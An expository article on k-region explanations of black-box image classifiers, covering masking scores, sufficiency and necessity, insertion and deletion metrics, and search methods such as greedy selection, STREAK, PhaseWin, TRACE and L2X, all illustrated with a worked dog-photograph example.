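# Explaining black-box image classifiers by selecting a fixed number of image regions

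## What a k-region explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "sunflower" or "washbasin". Most are now neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and people can rarely tell from the parameters why a photograph was classified as "dog". Another way to investigate is to cover parts of the image, run the classifier again, and see how the output changes. This treats the classifier as a black box, which means we can get its output for any image but don't use its internals.

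A k-region explanation presents at most k regions of an image (five, say) as the reason for a classifier's prediction. To find them, one divides the image into regions and selects the set that gives the predicted class the highest probability when the rest of the image is covered.

### Regions, masking and the score

Each piece is a region, and n is the number of regions in the image. Most often a region is a superpixel, a patch of adjacent pixels with similar colour. Single pixels are poor units because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of them and one pixel alone means nothing to a reader. The usual algorithm is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes step by step. SLIC spreads cluster centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, using a distance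 that combines colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats until the assignments settle. The resulting superpixels are roughly equal in size, and their borders tend to follow those of objects. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts each image into 50 superpixels of about a thousand pixels each.

Regions are conventionally superpixels, but other divisions work. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the image into a grid of square patches, ranks them with an existing heatmap method, and groups patches of neighbouring rank into regions. A region can therefore consist of squares scattered over the image.

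A classifier accepts only complete images, so a hidden region must be replaced with something, such as black, the dataset's average colour, or a blurred copy of the original. This replacement is called the fill value, and the result can depend on it. Given a fill value, every set S of regions has a score f(S), usually the probability of the predicted class when only the regions in S are visible. Computing each score takes one query to the classifier.

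Some model behaviour cannot be described this way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express the reason for the label.

### Choosing the k regions

The task is now a problem about sets:

maximise f(S) over all sets S with |S| ≤ k,

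where |S| is the number of regions in S. The rule |S| ≤ k is the cardinality constraint, and the winning set is the subset explanation. This formulation for image classifiers comes from Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, a paper mainly about fast algorithms for maximising set functions. Their test case was Inception V3, an image network that they retrained to tell five kinds of flower apart. They divided each photograph into at most 30 SLIC superpixels, set k to 5, and let f(S) be the likelihood of the flower's label. Ribeiro and colleagues had already limited explanations to a few superpixels in their method LIME, but LIME first fits a simple model that imitates the classifier and takes the regions from that. Elenberg and colleagues dropped the go-between and scored the sets directly.

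An invented example shows the arithmetic. A photograph of a dog on a lawn has four regions: ear (E), muzzle (M), body (B) and grass (G). The classifier gives "dog" these probabilities:

| Regions visible | f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| one | E 0.10, M 0.12, B 0.30, G 0.05 |
| two | EM 0.85, EB 0.35, EG 0.12, MB 0.38, MG 0.14, BG 0.33 |
| three | EMB 0.92, EMG 0.86, EBG 0.37, MBG 0.40 |
| all four | 0.95 |

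For k = 2 there are six pairs to compare. EM scores highest, at 0.85, so the explanation is the ear and the muzzle. MB scores only 0.38, and no single region scores above 0.30. The body scores highest alone, while the ear and the muzzle score very low, so single-region scores would not have identified this pair. Adding the ear to a blank image raises the score by 0.08, but adding it to the muzzle raises the score by 0.73. Because regions can work together like this, ranking single regions is no substitute for comparing sets.

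Comparing all the sets soon becomes impractical. An image with 30 regions has 142,506 sets of five, or 174,437 sets if smaller ones count too. Elenberg and colleagues note that one query to a large network can take a few seconds. Even at one second per query, testing every set of five would take about 40 hours for a single image. With 50 regions, there are more than two million sets of five. Practical methods therefore examine only a small share of the sets, commonly by greedy selection, which adds the most helpful region at each step.

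### Why k is fixed, and the reverse problem

Without a limit on the number of regions, the best set in the dog example is the whole photograph, which scores 0.95 but doesn't show which regions matter. Elenberg and colleagues limit the set so that it contains only the most important superpixels, few enough for a person to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise suggest making the limit as large as the user can handle.

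There is no precise rule for how large k should be. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's argument that people hold about seven items in working memory. Its own experiments used written rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, not images. Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, so the number of items is probably only part of what makes an explanation easy to use. Elenberg and colleagues give no argument for five in particular. The area that five regions cover also depends on how many regions the image is divided into. They cover about a sixth of the image if there are 30 regions and about a tenth if there are 50.

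One can also turn the problem round, fix the score and let the size vary:

minimise |S| over all sets S with f(S) ≥ t,

where t is a confidence threshold. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, set the two problems side by side in a framework that covers 26 explanation methods. The reverse problem is the older of the two for images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took photographs that a network had assigned to the right type of scene and removed segments one at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. When they used object outlines drawn by people as the segments, the bed survived in 87% of the bedrooms.

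In the dog example, a threshold of 0.8 gives EM again. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a stricter rule. The visible superpixels must keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest are blurred, and no smaller set inside them may do the same. For the dog, 90% of 0.95 is 0.855, and EM misses it by 0.005. Two sets of three regions pass: EMB, which includes the dog's body, scores 0.92, and EMG, which includes the grass, scores 0.86. Real images also often have several such minimal sets. Fixing k hides this ambiguity, since for k = 3 only EMB is reported.

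In the table, adding a region always raises the score. With a real classifier it may not, as Elenberg and colleagues point out, so the constraint is "at most k" rather than "exactly k". *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a small set of pixels that ResNet50, a widely used network, labels "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, although the whole photograph is labeled "ladybug".

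They also show that whether a set of pixels counts as an explanation depends on what it has to preserve. ResNet50 labels one of their images "washbasin" with probability 0.6. A tiny set of pixels is enough to keep that label on top, but with a probability of only 0.04, so the set would fail under a score based on class probability.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A high f(S) means that the chosen regions alone nearly restore the prediction. This is sufficiency. Necessity concerns the opposite intervention, hiding the chosen regions and leaving everything else in view. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions with a tolerance ε. A set is ε-sufficient if the output with only that set visible lies within ε of the output on the whole image. It is ε-necessary if hiding the set brings the output within ε of the output with nothing visible.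 (The paper averages over many possible fills; a single fill value is the simplest case.)

The most sufficient set of regions can differ from the most necessary one. Here, the most sufficient pair is EM and the most necessary pair is MB. EM is 0.10-sufficient because its score of 0.85 is 0.10 below the full image's 0.95, but hiding EM still leaves the body and grass with 0.33, well above the blank image's 0.02. MB scores only 0.38 on its own, but hiding it leaves the ear and grass with 0.12, which makes MB 0.10-necessary. A photograph of two dogs, an example from *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021), shows why a sufficient set may not be necessary. Either dog is enough for the label "dog", so removing just one does not change the label.

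EM and MB share the muzzle, and a theorem in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* shows that they must share at least one region. If a sufficient set stays sufficient whatever other regions are added, as EM does here, it must overlap every necessary set, provided that ε is less than half the gap between the whole image and the blank one. Combining the two pairs gives EMB, which is both 0.03-sufficient and 0.03-necessary but uses three regions instead of two.

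Many recent methods maximise a combination of the two properties. Gu and colleagues add f(S) to one minus the score of the remaining regions. EM then scores 0.85 + 0.67 = 1.52 and MB scores 0.38 + 0.88 = 1.26, so EM ranks higher on this measure too. With other numbers the measures could disagree, so "the best k regions" is meaningful only for a specified score.

### Insertion and deletion scores

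The most common measures of quality apply to an ordering of the regions, from most to least important, rather than to a single set. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced them for pixels, and they apply unchanged to regions. The insertion score is computed by revealing the regions in order on a blank or heavily blurred image and plotting the class probability against the share of the image revealed. The score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The deletion score is the area under the corresponding curve when the regions are hidden in the same order, starting from the complete image. Lower is better, because a good ordering makes the probability drop sharply early on.

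When all regions have the same size, the area is the average of the scores after each step, which is how Gu and colleagues compute it. In the dog example, inserting regions in the order M, E, B, G gives scores of 0.12, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.95, an average of 0.71. Deleting them in the same order gives 0.37, 0.33, 0.05 and 0.02, an average of 0.19.

| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
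|---|---|---|
| M, E, B, G | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| M, B, E, G | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| B, M, E, G | 0.64 | 0.26 |

No order beats M, E, B, G on insertion or M, B, E, G on deletion, so the two measures have different best orders even with four regions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts by testing the classifier on images close to the original, whereas insertion starts with a canvas far from it.

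Ordering the regions is closely related to choosing a fixed-size set. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines the ideal ordering as the one with the largest total score, summed over its first region, its first two, its first three and so on. But in an ordering, each set contains the one before it, and the best sets of different sizes need not be nested. For the dog, the best single region is B and the best pair is EM, which does not contain B. A method that aims for the highest insertion score would put the muzzle first, while a method that solves the problem for k = 1 would return the body.

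### Faithfulness and human-relevant evidence

The value of f(S) does not depend on human judgement. Suppose that E were a kennel and M a lead, with every number in the table unchanged. The same pair would still have the highest score, 0.85, but a person who saw only a kennel and a lead would see no dog. A set is faithful if it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Whether it is also human-relevant evidence, meaning the parts that people would mark as showing the class or would need to recognise it, is therefore a separate question. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction for language models, between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For those models, the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

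An explanation can be correct about the classifier without matching what a person sees in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that includes the road would be correct, but it would score lower in any test that compares it with a box drawn around the car. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) includes a small region with whiskers and parts of a face that a classifier labels "seal" with over 90% confidence, though a person would struggle to say what it shows. Kelly and Chockler say explicitly that they do not claim their minimal sets are easier to interpret than other explanations.

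Measurements on brain scans show that an explanation can agree more closely with radiologists without becoming clearly more faithful to the classifier. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura et al., 2026) compares ordinary training of a network that distinguishes three types of tumour with training that adds an objective rewarding consistent heatmaps. The explanations were heatmaps rather than sets of k regions, but the same tests apply. With the added objective, the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. Earlier research had also found that parts of these scans outside the tumour are enough to predict its type. If a classifier uses those parts,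 a faithful explanation would have to highlight them, and a radiologist would mark it wrong.

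## Search algorithms that choose the regions

Once the candidate regions, the fill value and the score are fixed, choosing k regions is a search problem, and the computation it takes is measured by the number of times the classifier runs. Checking every set would take too many runs, so each algorithm below scores only a small selection of sets and can miss the best set if it is not among them.

### Greedy selection

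Greedy selection starts from a blank image and adds one region at a time. At each step it tries every region still hidden and computes its marginal gain, the rise in the score from adding that region to the ones already chosen. It keeps the region with the largest gain and stops after k steps.

For the dog photograph with k = 2, greedy selection first scores the four single regions, and the body scores highest, at 0.30. It then scores the three pairs that contain the body: 0.35 with the ear, 0.38 with the muzzle and 0.33 with the grass. It returns the body and the muzzle. It never scores the ear and muzzle together, which would give 0.85, because the body stays in every later set. With k = 3, the same run then adds the ear and reaches 0.92, the best score for any three regions, so choosing the body first rules out the best result for k = 2 but not for k = 3.

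The first step of the greedy search takes n queries, the second takes n − 1, and so on, for a total of nk − k(k − 1)/2 after k steps. With 30 regions and k = 5, that is 140 queries, compared with 174,437 to check every set of up to five regions.

The usual greedy search adds k regions even if every remaining region would lower the score. Since the constraint is "at most k", it makes sense to return the best-scoring set found along the way, which requires no extra model evaluations.

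A common shortcut, lazy greedy, stores each region's gain from earlier steps and rescores only the regions whose stored gain is high enough that they could still be the best choice. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, put the reduction in evaluations at about 30%. The shortcut is safe only if the score is submodular, meaning that a region's gain never increases as more regions are selected. The score in the dog example is not submodular. The ear adds 0.08 to a blank image and 0.05 to the body, but 0.54 to the body and muzzle together, so a low stored gain doesn't justify skipping it.

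### Swaps, thresholds and random choices

One remedy is to let the search remove regions it has already chosen. Elenberg and colleagues used one such method, local search, as a baseline in a regression task. It starts with the first k items to arrive, then swaps each later item for the member whose replacement improves the score most, if any swap improves it. On the dog photograph, this finds the ear and muzzle from every starting pair, but the test is weak because the search scores five of the six possible pairs. For n regions, local search takes 1 + k(n − k) queries, or 126 when n = 30 and k = 5, slightly fewer than greedy selection. Because it swaps one region at a time, it can miss an improvement that requires two new regions at once.

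STREAK, the algorithm Elenberg and colleagues proposed for image explanations, processes each region once, in random order, and immediately keeps or rejects it. It keeps a region if it has kept fewer than k regions so far and the region's marginal gain is at least τ/k. τ is a target for the total gain, because k regions that each add at least τ/k add at least τ together.

A good value of τ depends on the best achievable score, which is unknown in advance. STREAK therefore runs many copies of the procedure in parallel, each with its own τ. The values form a grid from (1 − ε)m/(9k²) to mk, where m is the highest score of any single region so far. Each value is 1 − ε times the next larger one. When a new region scores above m, the grid moves up, and new copies start with empty sets. At the end, STREAK returns the best set from any copy, or the best single region if that scores higher.

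On the dog photograph, the copy with τ = 0.12 accepts a region only if it adds at least 0.06 to the score. If the order is muzzle, ear, grass, body, the copy accepts the muzzle, which adds 0.10, and then the ear, which adds 0.73 and fills the set for a score of 0.85. If the body comes first, the copy accepts it with a gain of 0.28 and then the muzzle with a gain of 0.08, and the score is 0.38, the same as with greedy selection. If the grid is fine enough, STREAK finds the best pair in 8 of the 24 possible orders, those where both the ear and the muzzle come before the body. The random order sometimes helps because the region with the largest gain on its own can arrive after the set is full.

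STREAK makes one pass over the regions instead of k, but it can need more queries than greedy selection because every copy may need its own query for each new region. With k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the grid holds about 68 values, so 30 regions could take up to about 2,000 queries, compared with 140 for greedy selection. The real number is lower, because copies that hold the same set can share a query and full copies need none. A coarser grid also reduces the number of queries, since ε = 0.5 requires only about 11 copies. STREAK is mainly useful for data streams too long to keep in memory, and 30 superpixels fit in memory. Elenberg and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up for images over LIME, not over greedy selection.

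Conveniently for classifiers, STREAK's threshold is always positive, so the algorithm never adds a region that lowers the score and can return fewer than k regions.

Residual random greedy randomizes the choice of region at each step. Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017) studied it in *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, mainly for constraints more complicated than a limit on size. With a limit of k regions, step i computes the gain of every remaining region, takes the k − i + 1 regions with the largest gains, and adds one of them at random. The first step picks among the top k regions, and the last step always takes the top region, as ordinary greedy selection does.

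With k = 2, the first step picks the body or the muzzle with equal probability. Picking the muzzle leads to the best pair, because the ear then has the largest gain, while picking the body leads to 0.38 again. One run therefore finds the best pair half the time. Each run takes as many queries as greedy selection, and keeping the best result from five runs would miss the best pair with probability 1/32.

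Chen and colleagues tried the method on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a cat. The classifier gave "Bernese mountain dog" a probability of 0.44, with another Swiss breed second at 0.21 and "Egyptian cat" at 0.0044. They divided the image into 25 superpixels and set k to 10, which takes 205 queries per run. Residual random greedy selected the dog's entire head. Standard greedy selection covered only the dog's nose and a small part of its body, and it also included the cat's head. Its ten regions scored lower than those chosen by residual random greedy. With ten regions chosen at random, the probability never rose above 0.0005.

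The lower score shows that greedy selection missed a better set of regions. Chen and colleagues also call the cat's head a mistake, but its presence alone isn't evidence of one. The classifier might give the dog label a higher probability when part of the cat is visible, and then a faithful explanation could include it. Standard greedy selection also has to add ten regions, whether or not they are useful. This example is a single photograph, and in their other experiments, on regression, video summaries and genetic sequences, the two methods performed about equally, with standard greedy selection often doing slightly better.

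### Ordering all the regions: LIMA and PhaseWin

Since 2024, a series of papers has applied greedy selection to more elaborate scores, usually running it until every region is ranked. The first was *Less Is More*, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied residual random greedy). Later papers call its method LIMA.

LIMA uses an existing heatmap to rank patches by importance, then groups patches with neighbouring ranks into regions. With a 10 by 10 grid and 25 regions, the four most important patches form the first region, the next four the second, and so on. A good heatmap gives the search useful regions to start from, but a poor one can group a useful patch with three irrelevant ones, which the search cannot separate.

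The score of a set is the sum of four parts, which have equal weight by default:

- Confidence is high when a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty is sure about the visible regions. The network assigns an amount of evidence e to each of K classes, and the score is 1 − K/Σ(e + 1), which is zero when there is no evidence at all.
- Effectiveness rewards variety. For each chosen region it takes the distance to the most similar other chosen region, measured on the features that a network computes from them, and adds up these distances.
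- Consistency measures how closely the features of the visible regions match a target, which is either the features of the whole image or the last-layer weights of the class.
- Collaboration is one minus the same similarity for the rest of the image, so it is high when hiding the chosen regions removes what matters.

The last two parts of LIMA's objective are versions of sufficiency and necessity. The effectiveness part does not involve the class, so the search can choose a region partly because it looks unlike the regions already chosen. LIMA therefore solves a different problem from finding the k regions that give the class the highest probability. It also needs more access than a black-box classifier gives, since it uses internal features and a specially trained network.

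The search is ordinary greedy selection, but evaluating each candidate set requires two images, one showing the chosen regions and one showing the rest. If the heatmap comes from a black-box method, producing it requires additional queries. Gu and colleagues count 5,000 queries per image for RISE and 1,536 for the method in *Making Sense of Dependence*.

Ordering all n regions greedily requires n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 scores. With two queries per score, the total is n(n + 1) queries, so doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the total. This comes to 2,550 queries for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100. In 2025, Gu and colleagues measured averages of 2,549 and 10,100 queries on an object detector called Grounding DINO.

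PhaseWin tries to avoid this growth by not rescoring every region at every step. It works in phases:

1. Score every remaining region and accept the one with the largest gain. This region is the anchor, and its gain sets the standard for the phase.
2. Compare the other gains with two fixed fractions of the anchor's gain. Regions above the higher threshold enter a pool, regions below the lower one drop out for good, and those in between wait for the next phase.
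3. Sort the pool by the gains from step 1 and put the top regions, usually 16, into a window. Rescore only the most promising of them, and accept or postpone each one according to its new gain. Refill the window from the pool.
4. When a new gain falls too far below the current standard, end the phase and start again with a full scan.

Suppose that the thresholds on the dog photograph are 50% and 30% of the anchor's gain. The body is the anchor, with a gain of 0.28. The muzzle's gain of 0.10 lies between the thresholds, so PhaseWin keeps it for the next phase. The ear's gain of 0.08 is just below the lower threshold of 0.084, so PhaseWin discards it along with the grass. Although k = 3 allows a third region, the search ends with the body and muzzle at a score of 0.38, whereas greedy selection reaches 0.92. If the lower threshold is 10% instead, PhaseWin keeps the ear. In the second phase the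 muzzle is the anchor, the ear enters the pool, and rescoring gives it a gain of 0.54. In practice, Gu and colleagues set the lower threshold so low that PhaseWin rarely discards anything, so most of the saving in computation has to come from the window.

They prove that the number of queries grows linearly with n, assuming that the evidence in the image falls into a limited number of groups. The first region from a group must provide most of the group's gain, and further regions from it must add little. The number of phases is then at most one more than the number of groups, and each phase uses at most a fixed multiple of n queries. If a finer division of the image also splits the evidence into more groups, the bound is no longer linear.

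PhaseWin made clearly fewer queries than greedy selection in tests, but the results do not establish how the saving changes with the number of regions. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained on images and their captions, PhaseWin took 872 queries on average and greedy selection took 1,736. That greedy count corresponds to about 41 regions rather than the nominal 50, because SLIC treats the requested number as approximate. The saving was larger for Grounding DINO, with 537 queries against 2,549 at 50 regions. At 100 regions, however, PhaseWin needed 2,853 queries, 5.3 times as many, while the greedy count only quadrupled. Gu and colleagues also doubled the window and made the stopping rule stricter for 100 regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of regions, but it certainly does not show linear growth.

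PhaseWin appears to do better in a test on image captions. When the images were divided into more regions, greedy search's query count rose from 2,932 to 4,169, while PhaseWin's stayed near 1,400. However, the two runs used language models of different sizes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of regions either. On another object model, Florence-2, PhaseWin used only about 14% fewer queries than greedy search. Gu and colleagues link this to regions that contribute more in combination than alone, which also cause the problem in the dog example.

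In about 13% of the real photographs used for classification, a region's gain in the first scan also poorly predicted what it would add later. These images accounted for most of the difference in quality between PhaseWin and greedy selection.

### Searching for the set directly: CoPAIR and TRACE

PhaseWin needs less computation than standard greedy selection but has the same main weakness, because it also starts with the region that scores best alone. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to avoid this, both using only the classifier's outputs.

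CoPAIR scores pairs of large regions, which it forms by merging neighbouring superpixels into groups. For an image with 64 superpixels, it forms 16 groups. It scores each group alone, keeps the best 14 and scores all 91 pairs among them. This takes 107 scores, whereas checking all pairs of the 64 superpixels would take 2,016. The best pair becomes the starting set, unless a single group scores nearly as well. If the score is still very low, CoPAIR adds one more group.

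A group can easily contain background as well as part of the object. CoPAIR therefore orders the superpixels in the starting set greedily, keeps just enough to reach 80% of the set's score, and releases the rest. Greedy selection or PhaseWin then continues from the superpixels that were kept. If the dog's ear and muzzle were two such groups, CoPAIR would find them at once. It would miss a combination of three groups if no two of them scored well together, and it would also miss small pieces of evidence scattered over many groups. Gu and colleagues intend it as a starting point for an ordering, not as a way to choose exactly k regions.

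TRACE does choose exactly k. It is a form of the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates, keeps the best and makes similar candidates more likely in the next round. In the standard setting, with k = 8 and 64 regions, it works as follows:

1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 sets of exactly eight regions. To draw a set, add random noise to each region's weight and take the eight highest totals.
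3. Score all 32 sets and keep the best seven, the elite.
4. Count how often each region appears in the elite. Raise the weights of frequent regions and lower those of rare ones, with a small correction so that no region becomes impossible.
5. Repeat until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen in any of them.

TRACE uses at most 160 queries in total, whatever the number of regions. Because it scores whole sets, it can select the ear and muzzle together even if neither looks useful alone. In the dog example, each random pair has a one in six chance of being correct, so the first round alone would almost certainly find the right pair.

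With 64 regions there are about 4.4 billion sets of eight, and 160 draws are very unlikely to include the best one. The method therefore depends on many other sets being nearly as good. Gu and colleagues estimate that if 0.5% of all sets reach at least 80% of the best score, 160 random draws have a 55% chance of including one of them. If the updates also multiply the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5 in each round, the chance rises to 88%. Both the 0.5% and the 1.5 are assumed, so the estimate illustrates what the method requires and doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

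Because the elite is small, it can miss a useful region by chance. A region that does not affect the score appears in each random set with probability 1/8, so it has a 39% chance of appearing in none of the seven elite sets. A region that is useful only in a rare combination has about the same chance of being missed in the first round. Under the standard settings, a missed region's sampling weight would fall to about a tenth of that of a region that appeared once. It can recover in later rounds, but there are only four.

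The sets that TRACE returns for different values of k overlap only moderately. On average, 43% of the regions in the set for k = 4 were among the top four of the set for k = 6, and only 28% were among the top four of the set for k = 16. Chance alone would give about 6%. Gu and colleagues conclude that changing k can change which regions are in the set, not just add regions to a stable core. This would be expected if the best sets are not nested. But a random search would produce the same pattern if many sets scored about equally and each run found a different one. Repeated runs with the same k would help distinguish these explanations.

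TRACE can also choose the first regions in a full ordering, using the same 80% rule as CoPAIR. Starting greedy selection from eight random regions instead did not improve the insertion score, so the benefit comes from the search and not just from skipping the first few greedy steps.

### Sets and full orderings

A full ordering of the regions gives a set of every size k, but each set must contain all the smaller ones. STREAK, residual random greedy and TRACE avoid that restriction but need a new run for each k.

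This difference affects comparisons of query counts. Gu and colleagues tested both kinds of output on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. They looked for regions that would produce the right answer when shown alone. A single TRACE set of ten regions succeeded in 255 of 270 cases, with about 165 queries each. A full greedy ordering succeeded in 268, with about 4,092 queries each, and a case counted as a success if any set along the ordering produced the right answer. Most of this roughly 25-fold gap in queries comes from ordering all 64 regions and from scoring the remainder of the image as well as the visible part. Greedy selection that stopped after ten regions and scored only the visible part would need 595 queries.

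The bracketed counts in the table are for 64 regions and k = 8, with one query per set unless otherwise noted. The count doubles for scores that also require a query on the rest of the image.

| Algorithm | Output | Number of queries | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | Set of k, or full ordering | nk − k(k − 1)/2 for a set (484); n(n + 1)/2 for an ordering (2,080) | Sets without the region that scores best alone |
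| Local search | Set of k | 1 + k(n − k) (449) | Improvements that need two swaps at once |
| STREAK | Set of at most k | Up to n per copy (about 5,200 for ε = 0.1, before copies share queries) | Good sets whose regions arrive after the set is full |
| Residual random greedy | Set of k | Same as greedy selection for each run (484) | Sets whose regions never rank near the top; results vary by run |
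| LIMA | Set of k, or full ordering | Twice greedy selection (968 for a set), plus the heatmap | The same as greedy selection, and evidence that the heatmap groups badly |
| PhaseWin | Full ordering, or its first k regions | Linear in n under assumptions; about half of greedy selection on classifiers with some 40 regions | The same as greedy selection, and regions whose gains rise late |
| CoPAIR | Start of a full ordering | 107 for the groups and pairs, then those of the search that continues | Combinations of three or more groups; fine detail within groups |
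| TRACE | Set of exactly k | Rounds × sets per round (160) | Rare good sets; regions that drop out of the elite early; better sets smaller than k |

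## Selectors trained or optimised by gradient

The algorithms described so far treat each region as either visible or hidden and search the combinations by querying the classifier repeatedly. If a region can instead be partly visible, with a value from 0 to 1, the classifier's output changes smoothly with that value. The gradient then gives the effect of a small change in each value, so a method can adjust all the regions at once. L2X uses gradients to train one network that selects k regions for any image, while extremal perturbations use them to find a new mask for each image.

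### L2X: one network for every image

*Learning to Explain* introduced L2X (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018, a different group from those behind LIMA and the study of residual random greedy). L2X's selector is a network that takes an image and gives each region a weight.

The selector's goal is to maximise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the content of the chosen regions and Y the classifier's label, treated as a random draw from its class probabilities. Then

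I(V; Y) = E[log p(Y | V)] − E[log p(Y)],

where E is the average over images and labels. The last term does not depend on the selector, so the best selector chooses the k regions from which the classifier's label is easiest to predict. Here p(Y | V) is the classifier's average output over all images that have the same pixels in those places. This makes the goal similar to maximising f(S), except that an average over real images replaces the fill value.

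That average is impossible to compute directly, because hardly any two photographs share the same pixels. L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, whose output q(Y | V) estimates it. Whatever the predictor does,

E[log p(Y | V)] ≥ E[log q(Y | V)],

with equality only if the estimate is exact. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. L2X trains both networks together to raise it, which improves the selection, the estimate or both. One predictor can handle every possible set because it always receives a full-size image with the hidden regions set to zero.

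Choosing k regions outright would block the gradient, so L2X uses a continuous relaxation during training:

1. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each region's weight. Taking the region with the highest total would give an exact random draw, with probabilities set by the weights.
2. Instead of taking the highest, divide the totals by a "temperature" of 0.1, exponentiate them and scale them to sum to one. At this low temperature, one region usually gets nearly all of the total.
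3. Do this k times with fresh noise, and give each region the highest of its k values.
4. Multiply the regions by these values and pass the result to the predictor.

After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the k regions with the largest weights.

The image experiment used the 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on 11,982 images, and it classified 99.7% of 1,984 test images correctly. They divided each 28 by 28 image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and set k to 4, so an explanation covers about 8% of the image. When they showed the classifier only the four selected patches, it gave the same label as for the whole image in 95.8% of cases.

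With two classes, always guessing the same one would match about half the time, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for random patches or for other methods on this test. Filling hidden patches with black also limits the test, because the background is black too, and an empty patch looks the same to the classifier whether or not L2X selects it. The gap on the left of a 3, which distinguishes it from an 8, can therefore never count as visible evidence.

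L2X runs the classifier only on complete images during training, so it never computes f(S) and learns from the predictor's estimate instead. The 95.8% from the later test is still important because it shows that the chosen patches also work for the classifier itself.

### Sampling exactly k regions

L2X draws its k regions independently, so the same region can come up twice. Suppose the selector gives the regions of the dog photograph probabilities of 0.40 for the ear, 0.40 for the muzzle, 0.15 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. Two independent draws pick the same region 34.5% of the time and the ear and muzzle 32% of the time. Gumbel-top-k, an alternative, adds noise once to each region's score and takes the k regions with the highest totals. It always returns two different regions in this example, and it picks the ear and muzzle 53% of the time.

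*Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) reviews several ways to get a gradient from such samples. A method by Xie and Ermon (2019) softens the top-k step by applying the softmax, the operation in step 2 above, k times in succession. This method scales poorly with k, and its gradients are biased, meaning they do not average to the correct value even over many samples. Another method lets the size of the set vary slightly around k and can also learn k.

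*SIMPLE* (2022) gives the network an exact sample of k regions and uses a smooth quantity, the probability that each region belongs to the set, only to calculate the gradient. In its experiments, this gave lower bias and variance than a common alternative that also uses exact samples but calculates the gradient from softened, noisy ones.

Exact samples also keep the predictor from seeing faint traces of regions that the explanation leaves out. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) point out in *From Pixels to Perception* that dimming a pixel can hide it from a person but make little difference to a network, which can still use the small pixel values.

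### Paying once in training

Once trained, L2X explains each image with a single pass through the selector and no queries to the classifier. Greedy selection of four patches from 49 takes 190 queries per image. Training L2X on the digits requires the classifier's output on each of the 11,982 training images, about as many queries as greedy selection makes for 63 images. This comparison excludes the computation needed to train L2X's two networks. Chen and colleagues measured total time on small artificial datasets and found that L2X explained 10,000 inputs in less time than LIME, even with training included.

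Training requires a large collection of suitable images, and each new classifier needs a new selector. The selector learns what works on average, so it can choose badly for an unusual photograph. A search would reveal a bad choice through a low f(S), but a user of L2X would need one more query to check the score. L2X is also trained for a single value of k, and its ranking of the regions may not give the best sets of other sizes.

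### When the selection gives away the class

The more serious problem is that the selector, which receives the whole image, can learn to classify it and encode the class in the positions of the regions it picks. The predictor then only needs to learn which positions go with which class, so the content of the regions hardly matters.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on all ten MNIST digits. With L2X limited to a single pixel, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. No single pixel contains that much information about a handwritten digit, so most of the information must come from which pixel the selector chose. The paper also proved that the code can be the best solution to the training problem. If the image determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained selector with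 a penalty for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one.

L2X uses a fixed k instead of a penalty, but the same thing can happen if the user picks the smallest k that keeps accuracy high. Jethani and colleagues chose k this way from candidates between 1 and 200, and ended up with a single pixel. Their result therefore doesn't show how much L2X relied on a code in the original experiment with four patches. There, the original classifier had to recognise the digits from the patches, and it had never been trained with the selector.

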